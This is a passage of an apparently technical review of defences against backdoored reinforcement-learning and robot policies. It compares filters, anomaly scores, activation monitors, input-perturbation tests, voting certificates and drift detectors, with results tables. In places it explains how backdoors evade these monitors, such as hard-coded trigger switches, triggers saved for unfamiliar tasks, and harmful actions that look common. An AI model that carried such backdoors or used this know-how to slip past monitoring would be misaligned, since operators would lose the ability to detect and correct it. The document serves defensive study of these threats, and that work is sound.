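| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 282 | 429 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 902 | 825 |

The last two columns suggest that the filter removed most of the trigger's effect. In Breakout, a filtered agent scored about the same with or without the trigger on the screen, and in Seaquest the trigger lowered its score by only 9%. The higher score with the trigger in Space Invaders is hard to explain, and too large to be chance. The damage came from the filter, which lowered the agents' normal scores by between 46% and 61% when there was no attack.

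Too few clean observations could produce this pattern. A sample of n observations can reveal at most n directions of variation, and Bharti and colleagues needed about 20,000 directions for Breakout. When Yu and colleagues timed the defences, they gave the filter 10 episodes of at most 2,000 steps each, or no more than 20,000 observations. Neighbouring frames in a game are also nearly identical, which leaves even fewer useful directions. If Yu and colleagues used the same sample for their main comparison, the filter would have discarded real parts of the picture, which could easily have included a ball only a few pixels wide. Bharti and colleagues' own results are consistent with this explanation, since their filtered scores rose as they added clean observations.

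On this reading, the two sets of results differ because the clean samples differ in size. The filter preserves ordinary play when the sample is large, but when the sample is small, it removes the patch and also lowers the score by about half. Rerunning Yu and colleagues' test with 33,000 well-separated observations would show whether this reading is correct.

The filter is slow in either case. Finding the directions takes time proportional to D³, and each projection takes time proportional to D², or roughly 800 million multiplications per observation in Breakout. Yu and colleagues spent 56 minutes preparing the filter, and running 1,000 episodes with it then took 77 minutes instead of 14. Vyas and colleagues, using the larger sample, reported that it ran for several days and took longer than training the agent.

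It also checks each observation separately. Chen and colleagues point out that such filters don't apply directly to triggers that unfold over many steps.

### Measuring distance from normal

A defender can leave the observation alone and raise an alarm if it lies too far from clean ones. The simplest score uses the same projection:

ρ(s) = ‖s − projection of s‖

The score is the distance between an observation and the safe subspace. For the three triggers in the earlier example, it is 9, about 2.1 and 0. Uddin and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of the clean scores, so about one clean observation in a hundred should exceed it.

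Like the projection, the score misses the part of a trigger that lies inside the safe subspace. Its AUROC was 0.98 to 1.00 when the triggers lay entirely outside that subspace. With whole triggers, it fell to 0.62 for SleeperNets, 0.53 for TrojDRL and 0.52 for Q-Incept, which is little better than guessing. TrojDRL's triggered observations were on average closer to the safe subspace than clean ones were, so an alarm based on distance would have tended to flag the clean ones. A small neural network could still tell triggered observations from clean ones perfectly in all four attacks, but the researchers had trained it on examples of both, which a defender who has never seen the trigger cannot do.

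A second weakness of distance scores is that harmless things can also be new. *TMT* (2026) tested this on vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The backdoored policies had learned from demonstrations instead of rewards, but the detection problem is much the same. The experiment used ten simulated household tasks and three attacks. BadVLA makes the robot fail, GoBA redirects it to a goal the attacker chooses, and DropVLA makes it open its gripper.

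The researchers first gave each detector clean recordings of all ten tasks. They then repeated the test with recordings of only three tasks and measured detection on the other seven. Deep SVDD scores the distance between the policy's internal representation and the centre of a sphere fitted to normal data. RND trains one network to copy another's outputs on normal data and uses the copying error as a stand-in for distance. ReDiffuser uses a related error. The table gives the AUROC on familiar tasks, then on new ones.

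| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.73 / 0.03 | 0.73 / 0.34 | 0.85 / 0.64 |
| RND | 1.00 / 0.45 | 0.97 / 0.19 | 0.91 / 0.59 |
| ReDiffuser | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.63 | 0.98 / 0.72 |

Most of these scores would be useful on familiar tasks, but nearly all of them drop sharply on new ones. Several fall well below 0.5, meaning triggered episodes usually looked more normal than harmless ones. Reversing Deep SVDD's score would turn 0.03 into 0.97 against BadVLA, but it would also turn 0.64 into 0.36 against DropVLA, and the defender doesn't know which attack to expect. ReDiffuser still caught every BadVLA episode on new tasks, with false alarms in 4% of harmless episodes. BadVLA disrupts the robot's movements, whereas GoBA produces a smooth, competent movement towards the wrong object.

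The difference between familiar and new tasks matters for anyone who plans to test a policy in an enclosed facility. A distance score fitted there measures how much conditions outside differ from those in the facility, and most of that difference may have nothing to do with an attacker.

### Replacing an observation with a prediction

Another way to clean a suspect observation is to work out what the agent should be seeing. *Recover Triggered States* proposes training a separate network to approximate how the environment changes from one step to the next. The system uses this network to recover a clean state and gives it to the agent in place of the triggered one. The method also takes the agent's actions into account during training, so that the agent chooses nearly the same action on a predicted state as on the real one.

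Unlike a projection, a prediction depends on earlier observations, so in principle this approach can handle some in-distribution triggers. For example, if the trigger in Breakout is a missing tile and no tile was about to be hit, a good model would predict a complete wall, and the agent would not see the gap.

This approach has three problems. If the trigger stays on the screen, the system has to base each new prediction on earlier predictions, and small errors can build up until the agent is reacting to predictions that no longer match the game. If the trigger is present from the first step, as a cross of lava in the starting layout would be, the system has no clean observations to predict from. A model that removes unexpected changes will also remove real ones, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

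When the trigger is an opponent standing still, the prediction could show the agent an opponent that is moving. The agent would then be responding to false information, even if the backdoor isn't activated.

### Counting unusual neurons

Vyas and colleagues proposed looking at neuron activity in the policy network for signs of a trigger that the observation alone does not show. They reasoned that even a natural-looking trigger has to change this activity to change the policy's action.

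They tested this in the version of LavaWorld where the lava moves from episode to episode and the trigger is a lava cross. They trained one clean agent and one backdoored agent, each on 60 million frames, and both succeeded in about 95% of trigger-free episodes. They then compared the activity of the backdoored agent's 256 neurons in 1,000 episodes where the goal was in view and 1,000 where the trigger was. Many neurons responded differently, and for some of them the difference was statistically significant under a Mann–Whitney test.

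The detector they built from this is simple and never needs to see a trigger during fitting.

1. Run the agent for 10,000 clean episodes and record the activity of 64 neurons.
2. For each neuron, set a low limit and a high limit from the recorded values. The best version used the 2nd and 98th percentiles.
3. During use, count the activations that fall outside their limits.
4. Flag the episode as triggered if the count exceeds a threshold.

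In the best version, the limits are set so that about 4% of clean activations fall outside them. With 64 neurons, a clean observation has an average of 2.56 neurons outside their limits, so a few are not a sign of a trigger. The detector raises an alarm when many neurons are outside their limits at once. This takes very little computation and does not require guessing what the trigger looks like.

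The best version caught 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. Its F1 score was 0.94 when triggered and clean episodes were about equally common. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, 100,000 episodes would produce 92 correct alarms and about 3,000 false ones. An operator would then investigate 34 alarms, on average, for each attack found.

The headline result also comes from the best of 720 settings. Vyas and colleagues tried nine combinations of limits with 80 thresholds each, and used triggered episodes to identify the best setting. Without triggered episodes, a defender could still choose a threshold that gives 3% false positives on clean episodes, but could not tell which limits catch the most triggers. This probably matters less than it might, because most of the nine combinations had an AUROC above 0.95.

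A more serious limit is that the test covered only one small gridworld and one type of trigger. The activation detector has not been tested on the missing tile in Breakout that defeated Bharti and colleagues' filter. An Atari agent sees far more variety than a LavaWorld agent, so its neurons may have much wider normal ranges.

It is also unclear whether the backdoor causes the unusual activity. A lava cross is a rare sight for a clean agent too, and rare sights can produce rare activations without any backdoor. Comparing views of the trigger with views of the goal does not separate these explanations, but showing the cross to the clean agent and counting its unusual neurons would. If the count were just as high, the method would be detecting unfamiliar scenes rather than backdoors. It would still be useful, but it would raise false alarms whenever something harmless and unfamiliar came into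 view.

Finally, the detector classifies whole episodes, which is too late to keep an agent out of the lava. Vyas and colleagues suggest that an alarm could trigger a transfer of control from a car to a human driver. That would require a version that classifies each step, and its errors would have to be measured again.

### Following activity from layer to layer

*TMT* describes a newer activation monitor that does decide during the episode and was designed to handle unfamiliar tasks. It runs two checks each time the robot's policy is called. One examines the tokens entering the main network, which are lists of numbers representing pieces of the image and instruction. A separate network has learned what clean tokens look like given the previous call's tokens, and the check measures how far the new tokens differ from that.

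The other check examines how the policy's tokens change from one layer to the next. Another network learns to predict these changes during clean operation, and the check averages the largest prediction errors. The reasoning is that a new task may change the policy's inputs while leaving the way each layer transforms its input much the same. The monitor raises an alarm if either check exceeds its threshold.

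The monitor produced these results in the simulated test on seven new tasks. The delay is the number of calls to the policy from the trigger's appearance to the first alarm, and each call yields a short series of actions.

| Attack | Triggered episodes caught | Harmless episodes flagged | Average delay in calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 0 |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.6% | 0.3 |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.7 |

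This is much better than the distance scores' results on the same tasks. Against DropVLA, the monitor's scores ranked the episodes perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but it still missed more than a quarter of the triggered episodes because the threshold, which the researchers had set using only clean episodes, was too high. A delay of 5.7 calls may also be too long when the attack makes the robot drop whatever it is holding.

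In a test on a real robot arm, with two new tasks and 30 episodes each, the monitor detected every GoBA episode and flagged no harmless ones. RND did equally well, so the test does not show that the more elaborate monitor was necessary.

The results on new tasks depend on the backdoor having already been triggered and detected on a familiar task. The second check watches only one pair of neighbouring layers, which the monitor selects after the first check has flagged such an episode. An attacker who saved the trigger for an unfamiliar task would therefore face only the first check. This matters most for DropVLA, where the first check alone caught only 15.2% of triggered episodes on new tasks. *TMT* also describes its comparison with other detectors as post hoc, which is a reason to wait for a fresh test before trusting the size of its lead.

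### Judging the whole agent by its sensitivities

Activation monitors detect poisoning when the trigger appears, but the teams in the IARPA programme had to judge finished agents without waiting for it. *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya et al., 2023) presents one method for doing this, which measures how strongly an agent's evaluation of its actions depends on each part of its observations.

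An action's advantage is how much better the agent expects it to be than its average choice in the same state. The method Vyas and colleagues describe calculates the Jacobian, a table showing how much each advantage changes when each number in the observation changes slightly. For an agent with three actions and a view of 49 squares, with one number per square, the table has 147 entries. A backdoored agent may react strongly to squares that should barely affect its choice, because those squares can be part of the trigger.

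No single entry can show whether an agent has a backdoor, because every LavaWorld agent should be sensitive to lava. Acharya and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on features from many clean and backdoored agents to estimate the probability that a new agent contains a backdoor. Vyas and colleagues report that it succeeded in two LavaWorld rounds of the programme in July and August 2023. Both rounds used in-distribution triggers, which pass through Bharti and colleagues' filter.

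This approach requires a large collection of agents already known to be clean or poisoned. The programme supplied 300 models for training and testing, but an ordinary buyer would have to produce them alone. If each took 60 million frames to train, as Vyas and colleagues' LavaWorld agents did, 300 would take 18 billion, which is impractical for someone who downloaded a policy because training even one was too expensive.

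Buyers could share the work of building a collection, but only if their agents are similar. An Atari agent's Jacobian has tens of thousands of columns, compared with 49 in the LavaWorld example, and the sensitivities in the two mean different things. The labelled backdoors must also resemble the real one. Chen and colleagues classify the method as a defence against altered observations, not against triggers made of an opponent's moves, so a policy that passed could still have a backdoor that makes it collapse when its opponent stands still.

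## Testing whether the agent's choices stay consistent

A policy consistency check tests how firmly an agent holds to its choices, rather than whether an observation or a neuron looks unusual. It compares the agent's choices with its past choices, its choices on altered inputs, or the choices of another policy. Altering inputs suits a defender who has only the finished agent, while comparing policies suits one who has the training data and the resources to train on it many times.

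### Disturbing the observation

Tests on altered inputs come from research on image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture. A normal classifier's answer depends on the whole picture, so corrupting the picture should make the answer vary, but a trigger tends to force the same answer whatever surrounds it. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) turned this difference into a runtime test. For an agent that sees images, the test works as follows.

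1. Make several copies of the current observation.
2. Blend each copy with a different clean observation, so that both pictures show through.
3. Give the blends to the policy and record the probability of each action.
4. Calculate the entropy of each set of probabilities, and raise an alarm if the average is too low.

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the actions:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

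The policy's entropy is 0 bits when it is certain of one action. With three actions, the entropy is at most 1.58 bits. The probabilities below are made up.

| Observation | Left | Stay | Right | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, blend 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| Ordinary, blend 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.49 |
| Ordinary, blend 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| Triggered, blend 1 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
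| Triggered, blend 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Triggered, blend 3 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The entropy averages 1.31 for the ordinary observation and 0.34 for the triggered one, so any threshold between those values would separate the two. In practice, the defender would calculate the entropy for many clean observations and set the threshold so that few fall below it.

STRIP needs clean observations and access to the agent's action probabilities. *SCALE-UP* (2023) describes a test that needs only the chosen label and few or no clean samples. The test multiplies every pixel value by 2, then by 3, and so on. The score is the fraction of these brightened copies that keep the original label, and a high score is a warning sign. For example, a triggered frame scores 1 if the agent chooses "stay" on it and on all five brightened copies. An ordinary frame scores 0.4 if the agent keeps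 its choice on only two of five copies.

Neither test has an obvious equivalent for a trigger that consists of an opponent's moves. Averaging two wrestlers' joint positions could produce a body that cannot stand, and the trigger also unfolds over many steps.

### A backdoor outside the network

Guo and Huang adapted both tests to three Atari games. Their backdoored agents usually lost only after at least seven bad actions in a row, so Guo and Huang counted only the first four steps after the trigger appeared, when an alarm could still save the game. The table gives the AUROC for ordinary TrojDRL backdoors, which the policy learns in training, and for a hard-coded version.

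| Game | STRIP, learned | STRIP, hard-coded | SCALE-UP, learned | SCALE-UP, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.879 | 0.475 | 0.832 | 0.495 |
| Breakout | 0.904 | 0.489 | 0.843 | 0.462 |
| Space Invaders | 0.917 | 0.482 | 0.847 | 0.471 |
| Average | 0.900 | 0.482 | 0.841 | 0.476 |

In every game, STRIP detected learned backdoors better than Guo and Huang's own monitor, which averaged 0.856 without using action probabilities. Neither test did better than guessing on hard-coded backdoors.

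In the hard-coded version, the attacker packs two policies into one program, one that plays normally and one that loses on purpose. An if-statement checks each observation for the trigger and switches to the losing policy when the trigger appears. This is not poisoned training, because the attacker leaves the data, rewards and simulator alone, and no network learns to respond to the trigger.

Guo and Huang attribute the failures to the hard-coded backdoor bypassing the learned parameters, which defeats any method that recovers the trigger by optimization. That explains why the trigger-recovery methods failed in the same experiment, but STRIP and SCALE-UP don't recover triggers. They more likely failed because altering the input accidentally disables the backdoor. Suppose the if-statement checks whether a patch pixel has a brightness of exactly 200. Blending it equally with a pixel of 100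 gives 150, so the condition fails and the normal policy runs. The blends of a triggered frame then look like the blends of any other frame. A trained network is less exact and will often still respond to a faded patch.

If this is right, both tests should recover when the if-statement also accepts faded and brightened patches. SCALE-UP's scores should also fall below 0.5 when the match has to be exact, because the normal policy will often choose a different action from the one the losing policy chose on the original frame. They do, but only slightly, so the explanation still needs a direct test.

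STRIP has failed in a similar way on image classifiers. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) describes a backdoor in the structure of the network. In a test on 20 images, the entropies were much the same with and without the trigger, and none crossed the alarm threshold.

The hard-coded case can't arise when a buyer receives only a file of weights and loads it into their own copy of a standard network, because the file can't add an if-statement to the buyer's code (although InfrectroRL's edited weights have a similar effect inside the network). Someone who uses an agent through an online interface can't rule out a hidden if-statement, and black-box tests are meant for that user.

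### Letting separately trained policies vote

A defender who holds the training data can compare policies instead of inputs. If 50 policies each learn from a different fiftieth of the data, one poisoned trajectory (the record of a single episode) can mislead only the policy that learned from it. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to produce the first certificates for offline reinforcement learning against general poisoning. Each certificate is a proof that, on a particular observation, no attacker who alters up to K trajectories can change the agent's action. The basic method has four steps.

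1. Assign each trajectory to one of the groups by a fixed rule that depends only on that trajectory. For Atari games, the rule adds up all its pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of groups.
2. Train one policy on each group.
3. At each step, let the policies vote and take the action with the most votes. A fixed order of actions settles ties.
4. Calculate K from the votes.

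If action a wins with n_a votes, then

K = ⌊(n_a − max_b(n_b + 1[b precedes a])) / 2⌋

The maximum is over every other action b. The term in square brackets adds one vote if b would win a tie, and the outer brackets mean rounding down. The formula divides by two because each misled policy can take a vote from the winner and give it to a rival.

Suppose 50 driving policies cast 32 votes for braking, 12 for steering left and 6 for steering right, and braking wins ties. Braking leads steering left by 20 votes, so K is 10. The next table shows the worst an attacker could do.

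| Policies misled | Brake | Steer left | Steer right | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 12 | 6 | Brake |
| 10 | 22 | 22 | 6 | Brake, on the tie rule |
| 11 | 21 | 23 | 6 | Steer left |

K counts additions and deletions. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes because it deletes the original from one group and may add the replacement to another. A K of 10 therefore covers ten additions or five replacements.

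The same formula works on votes from data that is already poisoned. The certificate covers every dataset within ten changes of the defender's. If the attacker made at most ten changes, the clean dataset is one of these, so it would have led to the same action. This is also true on triggered observations, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or which trajectories contain it.

The number of policies limits K. With 50 policies, K cannot exceed 25 even when the vote is unanimous. An attacker who puts the trigger in enough trajectories can teach it to all 50 policies, which will then agree on the attacker's action. The formula would still give a K of about 25, but the guarantee would not hold because the attacker had altered more than 25 trajectories.

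### How much poisoning the vote tolerates

Wu and colleagues tested the method on Freeway (a game about crossing a busy road), Breakout, and a driving simulation called Highway. These results are for DQN, a standard learning algorithm, with K averaged over every step of 20 episodes.

| Environment | Average K, 30 policies | Average K, 50 policies | Score, one policy trained on all the data | Score, 50 policies voting |
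|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 9.90 | 16.78 | 12.00 | 10.95 |
| Breakout | 1.08 | 2.07 | 97.60 | 60.25 |
| Highway | 4.38 | 7.16 | 28.90 | 29.05 |

Voting lowered scores slightly in Freeway and caused no measurable drop in Highway. The larger drop in Breakout may be partly due to chance, since the single policy's scores had a standard deviation of 117.

These certificates cover only a tiny fraction of each dataset. The Freeway data contained 121,892 trajectories, so even the largest possible K of 25 is 0.02% of them. In Breakout, it is 0.01%. The attack by Zhou and colleagues, which ruined offline agents by disguising rare behaviour, altered 1% of the data. To certify a single action against changes to the same share of Freeway trajectories (1,219), a defender would need at least 2,438 policies, each trained on about 50 trajectories.

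Wu and colleagues also tried to widen the lead by adding up votes from recent steps. In their example, six policies split three to three on the current observation, so K is 0. But over the last seven steps, the first action leads by 36 votes to 6. Switching all seven votes of a policy that always chose the first action would cut this lead of 30 by 14. The first action would still lead after two such switches but not three, so K rises to 2.

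Counting votes over several steps works only where the right action changes slowly. In Freeway, counting over four steps raised the average K slightly, to 17.16, without lowering the score. In Breakout, it cut the score from 60.25 to 14.95. In Highway, it cut the score from 29.05 to 13.43, because a driver who acts on a majority of old votes reacts late.

The voting is also slow. A version that chooses how many recent steps to count took 79 seconds to play a Freeway episode of up to 1,000 steps, compared with 2.5 seconds for a single policy.

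Stable actions at each step don't directly guarantee the final score, because one changed action leads to states the agent would not otherwise have visited. Wu and colleagues therefore followed every sequence of actions an attacker with a given K could cause and took the lowest score. The number of sequences grows so quickly that they stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. The method also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which rules out most real settings.

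### Limiting the influence of each trajectory

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed both restrictions by using differential privacy, which normally stops a trained model from revealing too much about any one person's data. Here it limits how much any one trajectory can affect the policy. Training caps the change that each trajectory can make to the network's weights and then adds random noise. The defender trains 50 policies this way, and all of them can use the whole dataset because the protection comes from the cap and the noise.

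For returns between 0 and b, one version of the guarantee is

J_poisoned ≥ e^(−ε) × (J_clean − bδ)

J is the return averaged over both the noise in training and chance in the environment. ε measures how far a given amount of poisoning could shift the probabilities of different outcomes, and δ is a small allowance for cases that ε does not cover. If ε is 0.69, then e^(−ε) is about 0.5, so when δ is negligible, an agent that averages a return of 16 without poisoning would still average at least 8 under any attack of that size. More poisoning means a larger ε and a weaker guarantee. The best results came from a related formula that tracks the accumulated effect of many noisy updates more tightly.

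Liu and colleagues report that an agent in Freeway is certain to keep at least half its return when 7.17% of the trajectories are poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Most of this roughly 900-fold difference seems to come from the size of the datasets. Their Freeway dataset had only 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 of them. COPA's 0.008% would be less than a tenth of one trajectory in that dataset, so it presumably refers to about 10 of the original 121,892. In Breakout, the same conversion gives 75 trajectories (2.05%) compared with 16 for COPA (0.0075%). Measured by the number of poisoned trajectories, the improvement is then about five- to sevenfold.

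Comparing the certificates for single actions is fairer, because Liu and colleagues ran COPA in the same setting as their own method. The figures are again for DQN.

| Game and method | Average return without an attack | Average number of trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, no noise | 20.1 | no guarantee |
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway, medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Breakout, no noise | 385.4 | no guarantee |
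| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout, medium noise | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout, high noise | 268.4 | 16.9 |

For about the same loss of performance, adding noise protected against nearly six times as many poisoned trajectories as COPA in Freeway, but only slightly more in Breakout. The noise method's guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence because the defender has to estimate the vote from a sample of 50 noisy policies, whereas COPA's guarantees are certain.

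An attacker who makes small changes in many places can still exceed these limits. With medium noise, a typical action in Freeway was safe against about 146 altered steps out of 2 million, or 0.007%. The TrojDRL attack needed to alter 0.025% of steps, which would be 500 in a dataset of this size. TrojDRL targets agents that learn from live play, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. Counting by trajectory would not help, because the 500 altered steps could fall in 500 different trajectories, more than half of those in the dataset.

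Wu and colleagues warn against relying on their guarantee if the attacker can change many trajectories or the training algorithm. A compromised rollout buffer, such as the one in TrojanentRL, could poison the data for all 50 policies after the defender has divided it.

### Why honest policies disagree

A certificate limits the damage from poisoning but doesn't detect it. A defender might also want to treat a split vote among the policies as a sign of poisoning, because some of them may have learned a trigger that the others haven't. This makes some sense in image classification, where a photograph of a stop sign has one correct label and competent classifiers should agree on it.

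An agent often has several equally good actions, such as the routes of equal length in LavaWorld. Fifty unpoisoned policies could easily split 25 to 25 between two of them. K would then be 0, even though the choice doesn't affect how well the agent performs.

The Breakout results suggest that such splits are common. Even without poisoned data, the average K was 2.07, which means that the winning action led by only about four to six votes out of 50. In Freeway, the average lead was about 34 to 36 votes. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent in Freeway moves forward on most steps, while a Breakout player keeps changing direction. They also say that a split may result from poisoning or from a difficult state.

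Separate training also makes the policies differ, because each sees a different part of the data. A few of the Freeway policies failed to learn the game. Opponents add more variation. Yu and colleagues found that the action probabilities of clean policies vary more in competitive games than in single-player ones.

Consistent action choices can also mislead a defender. If moving forward is nearly always right in Freeway, a policy may keep choosing it confidently no matter how STRIP blends the frame. The low entropy would then make ordinary frames look as if they contained a trigger.

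A defender could reduce these false alarms by considering how much each disagreement matters. DQN policies estimate the return of every action, so the defender could ignore a split when the minority's estimates for the two choices are almost equal. In LavaWorld, if a minority of 24 policies estimates a return of 0.82 for turning and 0.81 for stepping forward, the disagreement is no cause for concern. If those policies estimate 0 for stepping forward, they may be predicting a fall into lava, and the disagreement deserves a closer look. Poisoned data can also distort these estimates, so the rule would need testing against an attack before anyone relied on it.

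## Comparing actions with a record of normal behaviour

Unpoisoned policies often choose different actions in the same situation, so a second policy may be an unreliable standard for normal behaviour. The agent's own past behaviour may be a better one. A defender can run the agent where the trigger is absent, record how it usually acts, and raise an alarm if it later acts differently. In principle, this works whether the trigger is a pixel patch or an opponent's moves, because the defender doesn't need to look for the trigger.

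### A score for drifting probabilities

BehaviorGuard, the method of Yu and colleagues, works from the agent's action probabilities. The defender uses clean runs to calculate each action's mean probability, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, which measures how much that probability usually varies. At every later step, the drift score is

drift = ½ × Σ ((p − μ)/σ)²

where p is an action's current probability and the sum runs over all actions.

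Suppose an agent has two actions with mean probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and σ is 0.15 for both. If the agent now gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each is two standard deviations from its mean. Squaring gives 4 for both, so the drift score is 4. If clean probabilities followed a bell curve, about 5% of clean steps would score above 3.84. A single score of 4 is therefore weak evidence, so the detector evaluates a whole run instead.

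1. Average the drift scores over the run.
2. Estimate the density of the scores by placing a small bell curve on each one and averaging the curves. The density is high where scores cluster and low around isolated ones.
3. Calculate the tail statistic, which is the share of steps whose density falls below a cutoff. The cutoff is the 5th percentile of the densities in clean runs.
4. Convert the average drift and the tail statistic to standard deviations above their clean means, add them, and divide by √2.
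5. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs.

A run whose average drift is 2 standard deviations above normal and whose tail statistic is 1 standard deviation above normal gets a score of 3/√2, or about 2.1. At the chosen threshold, about one clean run in 20 will raise a false alarm.

Yu and colleagues tested the method against TrojDRL in four Atari games, and its AUROC was above 0.90 in all of them. The method also takes little computing time. Calibration took 1,000 episodes and 19 minutes, and the agent took 18% longer to run with the defence on, including the time spent replacing suspicious actions.

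### A signature that changes direction

Yu and colleagues' own measurements make it hard to accept as stated their claim that drift is a signature of backdoors that does not depend on the attack or the environment, and that appears even when the trigger is absent. In Breakout, the clean policy's drift scores were tightly clustered, and three variants of TrojDRL spread them out. In sumo wrestling, the clean scores were already spread out, and two BACKDOORL backdoors reduced the spread, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the fixed strategy that the backdoor imposes.

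A detector that looks for a wider spread of scores should struggle in the second case. For games with several agents, the researchers therefore added a third measure, the density change rate, which is the average change in density from one step to the next. The table shows its effect in three competitive games, each tested on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes.

| Game | AUROC, drift and tail only | AUROC, all three measures | Triggered episodes caught at 1% false positives, drift and tail only | Same, all three measures |
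|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.84 | 0.98 | 52% | 92% |
| Sumo | 0.80 | 0.96 | 45% | 88% |
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 0.82 | 0.97 | 50% | 90% |

The original two measures still did better than guessing, presumably because the triggered probabilities were far from their usual means even though they varied little. But the new measure alone scored 0.90 to 0.93, higher than the original two combined.

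Yu and colleagues say that the density change rate picks up the abrupt change when a backdoor activates, but it may simply be responding to a narrower spread of scores. Their algorithm computes the density from the run's own scores, so squeezing the same scores into half the width doubles the density everywhere and also doubles the differences in density between steps. The tail statistic falls when the scores bunch together, while the density change rate rises, so the full detector has one part that responds to widening and another that responds to narrowing. This is a sensible design, but the claim of a universal signature is now the much weaker claim that a backdoor changes the distribution in some way.

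The claim that a backdoored policy drifts from normal behaviour even without the trigger is weaker still. A hard-coded backdoor runs an ordinary policy until its if-statement finds the trigger, so until then its action probabilities are identical to that policy's. InfrectroRL, the attack that edits the weights of a trained policy, can also leave behaviour without the trigger almost unchanged. Such drift is probably a side effect of some backdoor training methods, and an attacker can use others.

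### Ordinary actions in the wrong place

BehaviorGuard computes its means over all clean steps, regardless of what the agent was looking at. Suppose a clean LavaWorld agent is always certain of its choice, and moves forward on 70% of steps, turns left on 15% and turns right on 15%. The standard deviations are then about 0.46 for moving forward and 0.36 for each turn.

| Step | Left | Right | Forward | Drift score |
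|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct left turn towards the gap | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Forward into the lava | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The fatal step forward scores a tenth as much as the correct turn because the agent usually moves forward. The score works best when a backdoor makes the agent repeat an action that is normally rare. Many targeted attacks in the literature do this, but an attacker can instead choose a common action that does harm only at the wrong moment.

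Pooling all the steps also hides how scores normally change during an episode. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested 15 anomaly detectors in six environments. The detectors were given clean episodes, each marked at the point where a fault would have started. Eight of the 15 appeared to detect a fault, because their scores rise or fall as an episode goes on even when nothing is wrong.

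The effect can be large. In an earlier comparison on a simulated moon lander, reported in *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) found that one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when they compared each faulty step only with clean steps at the same point in the episode.

Mittag and colleagues' detector keeps a separate mean and standard deviation for each time step. It counts deviations both above and below the mean, since a fault may lower a score as easily as raise it. BehaviorGuard could use both ideas. Matching by time step would help in a game that always unfolds in much the same way, but it would help less in LavaWorld, where the lava moves between episodes and the right action at step 10 may differ each time. There the defender needs to know which actions are normal given what the agent currently sees.

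### Whose behaviour counts as clean

Yu and colleagues assume that the defender has only the finished policy, which may be backdoored, and cannot retrain it. Yet their method needs μ and σ from clean executions. They suggest that a limited amount of offline interaction or old execution logs could supply these values, but it is unclear which policy would have produced those executions.

The record can come from running the suspect policy itself in an environment without the trigger. *TMT*, the monitor for robot policies, explicitly takes this approach. It counts a run as benign if no trigger appeared, whether or not the robot completed its task, and needs no second policy. Comparing against this baseline can reveal that the agent has started to behave differently, but not that it was already drifting before the trigger appeared, because that drift is part of the baseline.

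The defender could instead record a different policy that they know is clean. Comparing actions with that record could reveal drift in ordinary play, but it would also count every harmless difference between the two training runs as drift. A defender who has a trustworthy policy for the same job could also use it in place of the suspect one.

The suspect's own record is therefore the practical choice, but its value depends on how much of the job it covers. AUROC can hide gaps in that coverage. *TMT* adapted STRIP to robots and tested it against GoBA, the attack that redirects the robot. On familiar tasks, STRIP had an AUROC of 0.949 and caught 80.4% of triggered episodes. On new tasks, its AUROC was almost the same, at 0.940, but it caught only 4%. It still usually ranked triggered episodes above harmless ones, but the alarm threshold set on the familiar tasks was wrong for the new ones.

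Distance scores such as RND also failed to preserve the ranking. BehaviorGuard could have similar trouble, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it may need recalibrating when the agent meets new opponents or is updated.

### Scoring each action in context

PolicyGuard, Guo and Huang's method, analyses each action together with what the agent saw and did beforehand. The defender first records 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each in a clean environment, then fits a model in three stages.

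1. A neural network, the encoder, condenses each observation into a short list of numbers and adds the action to it.
2. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, reads these lists in order. Its memory after each step is a summary of the episode so far, made up of 256 numbers for Atari games and 128 for contests between simulated bodies. The memory after the last step also provides a summary of the whole episode.
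3. A Gaussian process learns to predict the episode's final reward from these summaries.

A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts an outcome from similar past cases and gives a posterior variance, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. PolicyGuard uses only the variance, not the predicted reward. The variance is low when the agent's behaviour resembles the clean record, because the model has plenty of similar cases, and should be high when the agent does something new.

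The model measures the similarity of two summaries with a function called a kernel:

similarity = exp(−d²/2)

Here d is the distance between the summaries, in units that the model learns. Identical summaries have a similarity of 1, and distant ones have a similarity close to 0. Comparing every new step with up to 4 million recorded ones would be far too slow, so the model learns a small set of representative summaries, called inducing points, to stand in for them. (Guo and Huang give their number as 600 in one place and 100 in another.)

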